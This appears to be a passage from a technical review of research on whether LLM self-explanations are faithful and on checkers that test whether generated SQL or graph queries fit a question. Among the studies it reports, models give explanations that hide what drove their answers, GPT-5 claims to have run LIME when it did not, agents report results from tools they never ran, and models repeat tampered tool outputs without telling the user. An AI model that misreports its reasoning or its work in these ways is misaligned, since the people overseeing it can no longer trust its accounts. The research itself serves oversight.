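A model can also mention a hint that did not influence its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore measures how often models mention a hint separately from how much the hint affects their answers, which it tests by altering the hint. The test uses arithmetic problems with hints that are right 75% of the time during training, so a model can reach about 75% accuracy by copying them. Changes to the training made models mention the hints more and follow wrong ones less, which suggests that training can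 improve faithfulness, at least on simple problems.

Edits to the reasoning text are most informative if they imply a particular new answer. Almost any damage to the text can make a model less accurate, so a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model used the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead counts how often the answer changes to the one the edited step implies. For the analyst's question, one could replace "fiscal quarter" with "calendar quarter" in the agent's reasoning and see whether the query then uses calendar dates.

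### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton and colleagues turned the comparison between influences and explanations into a score. They divide a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and define three quantities:

- The causal effect of a concept is the average change in the model's answers when the concept takes a different value. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the distribution of answers stays the same and grows as the distributions move apart.
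- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its altered versions.
- Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two across the concepts in a question. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 chose candidate A 26% of the time before the swap and 70% after it. The causal effect of gender is therefore

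```
0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42
```

The implied effect is 0, because no explanation mentioned gender.

Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to say which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: causal | GPT-4o: implied |
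|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, the correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had the largest effect. For GPT-3.5, the correlation is about 0.71, although its explanations also almost never mentioned wealth. Explanations can therefore have a serious omission even when the correlation is high, so the individual concepts are worth checking as well.

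Three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so the published scores also use data from the other questions. This changes GPT-4o's score to −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

To estimate the scores, Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, suggest other values, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. They then estimated the causal effects with a statistical model that assumed concepts of the same category have effects of similar size. They also used GPT-4o to judge which concepts each explanation presented as influential. They used a second statistical model to estimate the correlation for each question and for the whole set.

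They applied this to 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions show what the explanations omitted. In the bake-sale question, both GPT models answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the text no longer mentioned wealth, they often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a safety habit that the explanations left out. In a medical question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's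 answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it.

McMillan and colleagues tested explanations given after the answer, like the one the analyst requests about the missing filter, on 20 questions from each of the same two sets. When GPT-4.1-mini explained itself after answering, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.42 on social bias and from 0.17 to 0.06 on medicine. Two Llama models also scored lower in three of four comparisons, but the smaller one rose from 0.29 to 0.42 on medicine. The intervals are about 0.6 wide, so these results are only weak evidence that later explanations are worse.

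The method assumes that one can change each concept independently, which is harder to do with business data. If most inactive customers also have trial accounts, changing one column can produce an unusual table, and the model's answer may change because the table is unusual. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

### Self-explanations in entity resolution

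Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether "Calder" in one table and "Calder Ltd" in another are the same customer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B explain such decisions, using ten datasets that include products, restaurants and invented books.

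With each yes-or-no answer, the model scored the importance of every field or word and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the answer. The researchers used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

To test the scores, they deleted the 10% of fields or words that the model had rated most important, then larger shares up to 90%, and measured how accurately the model still matched the records. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall sharply after the first deletions. They measured faithfulness as the area under the accuracy curve, with a smaller area indicating more faithful scores. To test the proposed changes, they applied them to the records and asked the model again. They also compared the self-explanations with specialized methods that find important fields by repeatedly altering the records and observing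 how the model's answers change.

| Test | Self-explanations | Specialized methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area after deleting fields | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Area after deleting words | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Changes to fields that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The specialized methods have an advantage because they search using the same kind of change that the test uses. Even without that comparison, the self-explanations do poorly, since a fifth to a third or more of the changes that should have reversed the answer failed to do so.

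The results also depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-5 gave the most faithful scores, and the changes Claude proposed worked most often. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, but made little difference for Claude. All the models did much worse on an artificial dataset with 105 fields per record, which suggests they may also struggle with business tables that have many columns.

When Teofili and colleagues compared each model's rankings of the fields across different prompts, the rank correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, though a ranking should not depend much on how one asks for it. GPT-5 averaged about 0.6. Unless the prompt included examples, Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when an accurate explanation would help most. Llama and GPT-5 showed almost no such difference.

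The models were then asked how they had calculated the scores. Claude described a simple rule based on which fields differed, and said it had not run a formal method. GPT-5 usually claimed to have used LIME, a method that tests many altered inputs, and gave its formulas, but in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a variety of methods. None of the models had run a formal method, so a model's account of how it produced an explanation can be as unreliable as the explanation itself.

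Self-explanations can still suggest what to test. Teofili and colleagues collected the fields that a model named most often under the three prompts and ran the specialized methods on only those. The resulting explanations were almost as faithful as those from a full search and used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens. An auditor could likewise start by testing the factors that the analyst's agent names, and add obvious ones it omits, such as old queries in the prompt.

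### Answers from memory and answers from triples

A model given triples from a knowledge graph may be able to answer a question from its training alone. If it does so and then cites a triple as its source, the triple can support the answer, but the explanation is false because the model didn't use the triple to produce the answer.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this with 125 questions about Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, each question came with 50 triples, including the ones the reference query uses to reach its answer. In another, Canedo replaced all 50 with triples from a different question. One prompt told the models to use only the facts provided, and the other let them add their own knowledge. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely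 the words of an answer match the correct answers.

| Triples in the prompt | Only the facts provided | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The 0.231 comes almost entirely from memory. With the wrong triples, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. A company's customer data would be like the second group, because a model can't have memorized it. A correct answer about public data is therefore much weaker evidence that retrieval worked than a correct answer about customer data.

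When the prompt contained no facts, models given a strict instruction to use only the given facts scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 when a separate prompt asked them to answer as best they could. Canedo first compared models given triples and the strict instruction with models given neither, and concluded that triples made answers to complicated questions worse. This effect disappeared when both conditions included the strict instruction, and Canedo retracted the finding. A test of whether a model uses its data therefore has to give the same instructions with and without the data.

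Canedo kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced the rest with unrelated ones, which changed the answer score by only 0.003. The share of cited triples that were in the prompt fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. Canedo calls this share evidence faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether the model used the triples it cited. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised the share by 2.8 percentage points but lowered the answer score by 0.021.

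The triples from a different question were irrelevant but did not contradict what the models knew. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) created contradictions by changing facts in a football database, such as players' citizenship and clubs' home countries. They kept the tables consistent with one another and asked the same 214 questions about the original and altered versions. The models read rows directly from the tables, without SQL.

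| Model | One table | Joined tables | Joins, dates and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% → 100% | 95% → 89% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% → 100% | 95% → 85% | 77% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98% → 97% | 90% → 70% | 66% → 55% |

Each cell gives accuracy on the real data and then on the altered data. The models could read a single surprising value but were more likely to make mistakes when they had to use it in several steps of reasoning. Wang and Liu found that many explanations for changed answers cited real-world facts instead of the table. They have not yet counted how many of the wrong answers match the real data, so some of the drop in accuracy could have other causes.

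When a question requires both the given facts and the model's own knowledge, relying too heavily on the given facts is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports tests that changed a single link in a graph and asked questions that required following two links. Some answers ignored the change, and others applied it where the model should have used its own knowledge.

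### Right answers by wrong paths

A question about a graph often has a reference path, the chain of triples that a correct derivation follows. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) scores a model's path separately from its answer by counting the edits (triples added, removed or replaced) needed to turn that path into the reference path. Suppose the analyst asks who manages Calder's region. The reference path goes from Calder to South and from South to its manager, Mira. If a model instead follows a link from Calder to its account manager, who is also Mira, the answer is right but the path is two edits away. The same approach would give the wrong name for any customer whose account manager isn't also its regional manager.

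*The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz et al., 2026) tested eight small models this way. At each step, a program listed the links the model could follow, and the model chose one. On 101 questions about family relationships, Ministral 3 answered the most questions correctly (94.1%). Gemma 4 answered 91.1% correctly but followed the reference paths more closely. Its paths differed from them by an average of 0.16 edits, compared with 0.21 for Ministral 3. On a much larger graph, giving Llama 3.1 one worked example raised its accuracy from 25.7% to 35.1% but did not bring its paths closer to the reference paths.

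In these tests, the last item on the path was the answer, so the path faithfully recorded how the model reached it, even if the route was wrong. The path may not be faithful when the model writes the answer itself. With free-form answers, Ministral 3's path ended at a right answer for 30.3% of questions, but its written answer was right for 48.3%. So for at least 18% of questions, the right answer did not come from the end of the path. The model may have found it earlier on the path or remembered it, and Hernandez and colleagues did not separate these cases.

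In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about written passages, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step also led to the right answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) helps detect such cases in graph question answering by scoring whether the reasoning ends with full support from the graph, partial support or a fallback to the model's memory.

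### Does an executed query make self-explanations unnecessary?

One response to these results is to ignore the model's stated reasons and look at the query. The database computes the result from the query alone, so the query fully describes the computation. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar idea from chain-of-thought research, in which a separate program executes the model's steps so that they produce the answer.

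This argument is good as far as the computation goes, but the query only shows that the active filter is missing, not why the agent left it out. If the agent copied an old query, someone should correct that query before it affects other answers. If the agent misread the word "active", correcting the old query won't help. Asking the agent is an unreliable way to find out which happened, and running it again without the old query is better. The experiments on exam questions and record matching give only a rough idea of how unreliable asking is, because neither involved choosing between interpretations of a question.

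The query also doesn't show that the model used its result in the final text. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that ran their code, then secretly altered the numbers it returned. When the error was between 1% and 100%, the models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases on average, from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Rejecting a wrong number is sensible, but it means that a logged calculation does not prove where an answer came from. When six of the models received unaltered output, 99.8% of their answers were right, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown whether the answers came from the tool.

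Most of these models could solve the problems without a tool, but they would need one to find a company's revenue. An agent that has no other source for a figure will probably rely more on the tool's result. This is risky because models seldom mention their doubts in the final answer. When two Qwen models repeated an altered number, they noted a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated altered content from the code tool or a web search included a warning to the user.

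An agent can also compute the right value but not give it as its answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes agents that ran a chemistry simulator that produces very long reports. The agents computed the right value about equally often whether they saw the report in their prompt or had to look things up in a file, but they were less likely to answer with that value when they used the file.

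*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported results from tools they had never run, in up to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. The main cause was the surrounding software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. The models were older and the tools were simulated, so the rate is weak evidence about current products, but any agent with this design could have the same fault.

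Developers can test whether the model's reply depends on the query result by changing the result after the query runs and before the model writes its reply. If they replace "South, 250" with "North, 275", the reply should name North and 275. If it still names South, the model took its answer from somewhere else, perhaps from rows it had read earlier. If the reply names North but gives the same reason it gave for South, the reason did not come from the data.

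## Tests of checkers that compare the question with the query

Changing the query result before the model writes its reply shows whether the reply depends on the query, but not whether the query fits the question. A benchmark tests that fit by using a reference query. An analyst's new question has no reference query, so a checker has to accept or flag the agent's query based on the question, the schema and the query itself.

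Alrashed and colleagues at Google compared three checkers of this kind. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh session without the reasoning behind the query, since a model given its own reasoning may miss the same mistake again.

### Three ways to check a query

In a direct critique, the model reads the question, the schema and the query, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" in a single step. Many text-to-SQL systems already do this, so it served as the baseline.

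In back-translation, the model first translates the query into a question, using the schema but not the analyst's question, so that it can't copy her words. In a separate call, the model compares the two questions and scores how well they match from 1 to 5. The checker accepts the query if the score is at least 4. If the agent left out the trial filter, for example, a faithful back-translation would be "Which region has the highest average revenue per active customer?" The analyst's question excludes trial accounts and this one doesn't, so the score should be low.

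The third checker runs the agent's query on small invented databases. The model reads the question and schema, invents a plausible answer, and then invents a few rows for which that answer is correct. A program runs the query on these rows and flags it if the result differs from the invented answer. In another version, the model invents the rows first and then works out the answer.

This checker could catch the missing active filter, which doesn't change the result for the four real customers. If the model chose "South, 250" as the answer and invented a table that included an inactive customer like Elm, the faulty query would return "North, 200" instead. If every invented customer were active, the checker would miss the fault. Alrashed and colleagues therefore have the model create several test cases. They chose invented data partly because it can include missing values, duplicates and other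 awkward rows. A real database may also be too large for the prompt, and a random sample of it may contain nothing relevant.

SpotIt, the constraint-solver search described earlier, looks for revealing rows more systematically, but it needs a reference query to compare with. Two other methods do not need one. *DPC* (2026) builds a small database on which candidate queries give different results, which helps an agent choose between them. *SynSQL* (2026) generates databases from the question and the schema to test whole systems. Testing on these databases changed the ranking of the ten systems.

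### How many wrong queries they catch

Alrashed and colleagues tested the checkers on right and wrong queries for questions from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on public datasets. They labeled each question's reference query as right. They also took a query for each question from a strong text-to-SQL system and labeled it by execution accuracy, so the wrong queries were mistakes a model had actually made.

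| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Back-translation | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Invented databases | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Back-translation and invented databases | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

In the last two rows, a query passes only if every checker accepts it. The best single checker missed about six in ten wrong queries. Back-translation and invented databases work well together because they often miss different queries. Both accepted 40% of the wrong queries, close to the 0.658 × 0.595 = 39% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the direct critique lowered this to 36%, compared with the 30% expected if its errors were also independent, so the direct critique mostly finds errors that the other two also find.

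The false alarms also add up. Flagging a query only if all three checkers reject it instead lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.2% but catches only 8.6% of the wrong queries.

The researchers also examined 40 queries by hand after combining back-translation with invented databases. The wrong queries that passed often left out a requested column or had looser filters than the question required, for example `OR` in place of `AND`. A missing trial filter also loosens the conditions, so this weakness matters to the analyst. Some of the correct queries that failed had only solved the problem differently from the reference query, for example by taking a maximum instead of sorting the rows and keeping the first.

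Checking also takes time, on average 8 seconds for the direct critique, 41 for back-translation and 51 for invented databases. An agent that ran the last two in sequence would make the analyst wait more than a minute and a half.

### What a flag is worth

A flag's usefulness depends on how many queries are wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 queries, 25 of them wrong, and checks them with both back-translation and invented databases.

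| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Right queries | 23 | 52 | 75 |
| All queries | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 62 accepted queries, 10 are wrong, so the error rate is about 16%, down from 25%. But 23 of the 38 flagged queries are right, so an analyst who investigated every flag would waste most of her effort. With a better agent, an even larger share of the flags would be false. If only 10 of 100 queries were wrong, the pair would flag 6 wrong queries and 27 right ones.

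An agent can also abstain from answering when a checker flags the query. The system that Alrashed and colleagues used was right on 73.0% of questions when it answered all of them. When it answered only if all three checkers accepted the query, it answered 59.2% of the questions and was right on 83.1% of those.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses X points. With X = 1, answering everything scores 0.46 per question and using all three checkers scores 0.39. With X = 2, the scores are 0.19 and 0.29. The two policies score the same when X is about 1.4, so using all three checkers is better if the analyst considers a wrong answer more than about 1.4 times as bad as a right answer is good. At X = 1, the more lenient direct critique alone scores 0.47, slightly better than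 answering everything.

### The reference queries that the checker rejected

These calculations depend on the benchmark's labels being right. The invented-database checker rejected 1,067 reference queries, and each rejection counted as a false alarm. Alrashed and colleagues checked 90 of these queries by hand, 15 from each of six groups. Each of the three benchmarks had two groups, one for questions where the checker had accepted the generated query and one for questions where it had rejected that query too.

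| Generated query for the same question | Rejected reference queries | Wrong in the sample | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 358 | 43 of 45 | 345 |
| Also rejected | 709 | 20 of 45 | 329 |

An estimated 674 of the 1,067 reference queries were wrong, with a 99% interval of 359 to 910. The interval is wide because each group's estimate is based on only 15 queries. One question asks for the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, but its reference query filters for New York. Another asks how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia. Its reference query counts rows without removing duplicates, which gives the right count for Orange County but would give 36 instead of 16 for Loudoun County.

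The estimate also includes ambiguous questions, about a fifth of the 90, for which the reference query may follow one of several reasonable readings. About a quarter of the rejections were the checker's own errors. For example, on a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, the model invented a database that stored unknown heights as −1, which distorted the average.

After correcting for the faulty labels, Alrashed and colleagues estimate the checker's false-alarm rate at about 4% instead of 17%, and its catch rate at about 59% instead of 40%. In the example with 25 wrong queries, the checker would flag 15 wrong queries and 3 right ones, and the error rate among accepted queries would be 12.5%, compared with 19% using the uncorrected rates. They did not correct the rates for the combined checkers, so the 16% calculated above is probably too high.

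The corrected catch rate may be too high, because the researchers looked for faulty reference queries only among those the checker had rejected. Any faulty ones it accepted still count as correct. In a separate audit, Jin and colleagues found that 48 of 100 random questions from BIRD's development set needed correction. At that rate, about 740 of the set's 1,534 questions would be faulty, but the checker's rejections included only an estimated 349 faulty ones. Although the two audits used different standards, the comparison suggests that the checker may have missed about half of the faults.

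### Why back-translation needs a faithful description

A back-translation is a query description, and an unfaithful one can hide the error the checker is meant to catch. Suppose the query without the trial filter names its result `avg_paying_revenue`. The model might describe this as the average revenue of active paying customers, even though the query lacks that filter. The description would match the analyst's question, and the checker would accept the query.

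Keeping the analyst's question from the model does not prevent this, because the names in a query also suggest its purpose. The Cypher experiments by Pusch and colleagues give some idea of the risk, since one model misdescribed every query with a reversed relationship. A summary that leaves out a filter in the query causes a false alarm instead. Even the best model in those experiments got almost a quarter of its summaries wrong, mostly by leaving out a year.

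Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations*, tried to solve this problem by describing the result along with the query. In their main example, the user wants all the flight numbers for the Airbus A340-300, but the query counts the flights and returns 2. A plain back-translation of this query seemed to match the question. Their system, CycleSQL, works differently:

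1. It rewrites the query to fetch the rows behind the result, which here are flights 7 and 13.
2. It links each part of the query to those rows, such as the filter to the aircraft's name and the count to the table as a whole.
3. It turns this into text by fixed rules: for flights with this aircraft, "there are 2 flights in total".
4. A trained model judges whether the explanation supports the question. If it doesn't, CycleSQL tries the next candidate query.

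An explanation that mentions a total of two flights clearly does not answer a request for flight numbers, so the query fails the check.

CycleSQL raised the accuracy of one text-to-SQL model, RESDSQL-3B, from 79.4% to 82.0% on Spider's validation questions. A perfect checker choosing among the same candidates would have reached 86.9%, so CycleSQL achieved about a third of the possible gain. The results were worse when Fan and colleagues replaced CycleSQL's explanations with GPT-3.5's descriptions of the query, and a smaller version of RESDSQL sometimes did worse than with no checker.

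The explanations account for only part of the improvement. The trained model also saw the query and its result, and it had been trained on wrong queries that the tested systems produced for Spider's training questions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, RESDSQL-3B reached only 80.1%.

Explanations based on real rows can also omit the detail that distinguishes a right query from a wrong one. One question asks how many friends Kyle has. The table of friendships has one column for the student and another for the friend. The right query counts the rows in which Kyle is the student, while the wrong one counts those in which Kyle is the friend. CycleSQL's rules ignored the condition that joins the tables, so both queries got the same explanation, that the number of friends was 2.

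A checker that runs the query on invented databases avoids this problem because it doesn't have to describe the query. It still depends on how the model reads the question. If the model misreads "last quarter" and repeats the mistake when it invents the answer, the checker will miss it, as with SeQLean's two translations.

### Scores that predict whether a query is right

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, so that a company can decide how cautious to be. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared such scores on 800 BIRD questions for which GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries. Of these queries, 45% were correct. Richardson measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct query above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

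| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| How many of eight sampled queries give the same result | 0.613 |
| How many of the eight have the same text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgment | 0.776 |
| Both models' judgments combined | 0.822 |

Checking that a query ran and returned rows did not help determine whether it was right. Agreement between samples helped a little, but a model can make the same mistake in every sample, which was especially common on simple questions. The two judges did better together because they made different errors.

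Asking a model to review its own query was much less useful. GPT-4o-mini's revisions raised its accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, but it gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9. So a statement such as "I have double-checked this query" should not reassure an analyst.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, got a different ranking when they tested a production system's confidence score on answers by GPT-5.1. Agreement between samples predicted correctness better than the model judge already built into the system. A judge that gave a direct probability had mixed results on its own, but averaging its score with agreement beat agreement alone when a model supplied the labels. In Richardson's experiment, adding agreement to GPT-4o's judgment did not help. The two studies used different models, prompts and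 labels, so it is unclear which signal is better.

The production score performed poorly on BIRD, where it withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers but also 35.7% of the right ones. Much of the problem came from a check for unsupported claims in the text of the reply, such as a statement that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" based on a single count. The check found such claims in 30% of the answers, but 71.9% of those answers were right, almost the same as the 72.9% for all answers. Unsupported claims are a fault in their own right, but here they were almost useless as a sign that the query was wrong. A system should therefore report them separately from query errors.

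Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule, based mainly on how many of five sampled queries give the same result as the query shown. They finalized the rule before collecting any answers on Spider, where it withheld 8.8% of the right answers, compared with 49.0% under the old score. But it also withheld fewer of the wrong answers (35.6% instead of 54.8%).

The researchers also planted errors in correct answers to see whether the original score would catch them. It withheld all the answers with invented tables, bad joins or altered numbers, and 70% to 90% of those with less mechanical errors, such as a wrong time period. By comparison, it withheld only 43.7% of the answers in which the model had made real errors. The gap is large even though some of the altered answers would have been withheld without the planted errors. Tests with planted errors can therefore make a checker look much better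 than it will be in use.

Companies can train a smaller model as a checker, which costs less to run. Richardson's trained checkers reached an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones. The checker in *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) had similar difficulty with new databases, reaching 0.645, compared with 0.583 for an earlier trained checker that outputs only a score. The *TraceSQL* checker uses 67 named features, such as whether the question leaves the time period unclear and whether the query groups rows, so a developer can see what influenced a verdict. These trained checkers would be better suited to a company that can label queries on its own data than to a product that has to work on any database.

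### Abstention and its guarantees

A company can use a score to set a threshold below which the agent abstains. Richardson chose thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half. With all the signals combined and a target error rate of 30%, the agent answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those answers wrong. Agreement between samples could not meet the target at any threshold. The method Richardson used to obtain a formal guarantee could certify only a target of 40%, and the agent then answered 16% of the questions.

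Conformal risk control is another way to get a guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 508 questions from a version of Spider with less explicit wording. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and a program grouped those that returned the same result. The agent answered with the result from the largest group, and its confidence was that group's share of the queries.

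They used half the questions to set the threshold. To promise a risk of at most 10%, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

```
(wrong answers + 1) / (calibration questions + 1) ≤ 0.10
```

With 254 calibration questions, the agent may give up to 24 wrong answers, since 25 / 255 is just under 0.10. Abstentions do not count as wrong. The guarantee is that the agent will answer at most 10% of similar questions wrongly, on average.

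But "wrong" here is defined by the calibration labels, which came from comparing results on the benchmark's own database. Liu and colleagues compared these labels with a stricter test, which runs both queries on many databases, and with the judgments of two SQL experts who did not know how either test had labeled an answer.

| Labels used to measure the risk | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
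| The benchmark's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The experts judged the actual risk to be 17% to 20%, about twice the guaranteed level. These figures depend somewhat on how one treats questions the experts considered underspecified, but under every treatment the agent's risk was at least 6 percentage points higher than the risk calculated from its own labels.

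The stricter test did not solve the problem. It underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other, because it makes errors in both directions. The experts judged 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but only about 37% of the answers it rejected. Some of these errors come from faulty reference queries. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so both tests reject a query that finds the number. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

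The experts judged answers from only two models, both specialized in SQL, so the gap may differ in size for other agents. The dependence on labels would remain even with a stronger model, because conformal risk control treats its labels as correct.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee would not apply to any particular answer. Zhang distinguishes a certificate for one output, such as a check that "343" follows from the reported total, from a statistical guarantee about a population of requests. A 10% guarantee does not mean that the answer "South" has a 90% chance of being right. The guarantee also holds only if the analyst's questions resemble the ones used for calibration. A company that calibrated its agent on public benchmark questions would have no guarantee for questions about its own customers. It would need to calibrate on its own questions, labeled by people who know what "last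 quarter" and "active" mean at that company.

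## Tests of checkers built from a knowledge graph's ontology

Many knowledge graphs come with an ontology, and a program can test whether a query fits it. A company that queries such a graph may therefore be able to check its agent without labeled questions or a second model. An ontology can also give the direction of a relationship, while the models that looked for faults in Cypher queries had to guess a relationship's direction from its name.

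### How an ontology becomes a check

An ontology consists of statements called axioms. A domain axiom gives the class, or kind of thing, that a relation starts from, and a range axiom gives the class it leads to. In the analyst's graph, `inRegion` would have the domain Customer and the range Region. Under a disjointness axiom, nothing can belong to both of two classes, such as Customer and Region. A query that reverses the relation, to find what South is "in", treats the region South as a customer and so conflicts with these axioms.

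Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, give three examples from an invented graph:

| Question | What the query looks for | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Caught | Only people have birth dates, and no city is a person |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | False alarm | The data use `population`, but the ontology does not declare it |
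| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Missed | A birthplace links a person to a place, as it should |

Running the query for Dublin's birth date would also reveal the fault, because it returns nothing. The query for people born in Dublin returns a plausible list of names, and the checker can't detect that the user wanted founders because it isn't given the question. The checker would also accept the analyst's query without the trial filter, because averaging the revenue of trial customers breaks no rule about types.

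These checkers can also miss a query that leaves out a necessary class. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a benchmark built on DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The question is which country has the highest population, but the reference query doesn't require the answer to be a country, so it returns Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. A domain check would not flag the query, because villages also have populations.

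### Why published ontologies flag valid data

W3C's *RDF Schema 1.1*, the standard that defines domain and range, does not specify how software should use them. A data checker may use them to look for errors, and a reasoner may use them to infer new facts.

Suppose the graph records that Calder is in region South but not that Calder is a customer. Under the open-world reading, unrecorded facts may still be true, so a reasoner infers from the domain axiom that Calder is a customer. Under the closed-world reading, unrecorded facts count as false, so the record of Calder's region violates the axiom. A checker needs something like the closed-world reading to find errors, but many people write ontologies for inference.

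In *Test-driven Evaluation of Linked Data Quality*, Kontokostas, Westphal and colleagues turned axioms into SPARQL tests under the closed-world reading. In the English DBpedia, 33 million violations arose only because the graph didn't state the types of its entries and of the Wikipedia pages they link to. The researchers consider such gaps easy to fix and not proof of poor data.

Other ontologies contradict their data or omit terms that the data uses. The ontology of UniProt, a large database of proteins, declares that one property has decimal values, but all 139 stored values are integers. Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, uses four properties that its ontology doesn't declare, each at least 15,000 times. A checker that accepts only declared terms would flag every correct query that uses one of these four properties.

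Ontologies often lack disjointness axioms. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) examines three published ontologies, one of which has 511 classes and no disjointness axioms. With such an ontology, even a reversed relation isn't strictly a contradiction, because South could be both a region and a customer. Checkers therefore tend to rely on assumptions that aren't in the ontology.

### The claim that such checks raise accuracy

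Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, developed the Ontology-based Query Check and tested it with GPT-4 on questions about insurance data. One of their examples is a query for the policies that an agent sold:

```
?agent :soldByAgent ?policy .
?agent rdf:type :Agent .
```

In the ontology, `soldByAgent` leads from a policy to an agent, but the query uses it in the opposite direction. The program replaces the query's variables with placeholders, which turns the query into a graph of two triples. It then searches this graph and the ontology together for a subject whose class does not fit the relation's domain. When it finds one, it fills in a template to say that the property has domain Policy but its subject is an Agent. GPT-4 receives this message with the query and rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system reports that it doesn't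 know the answer.

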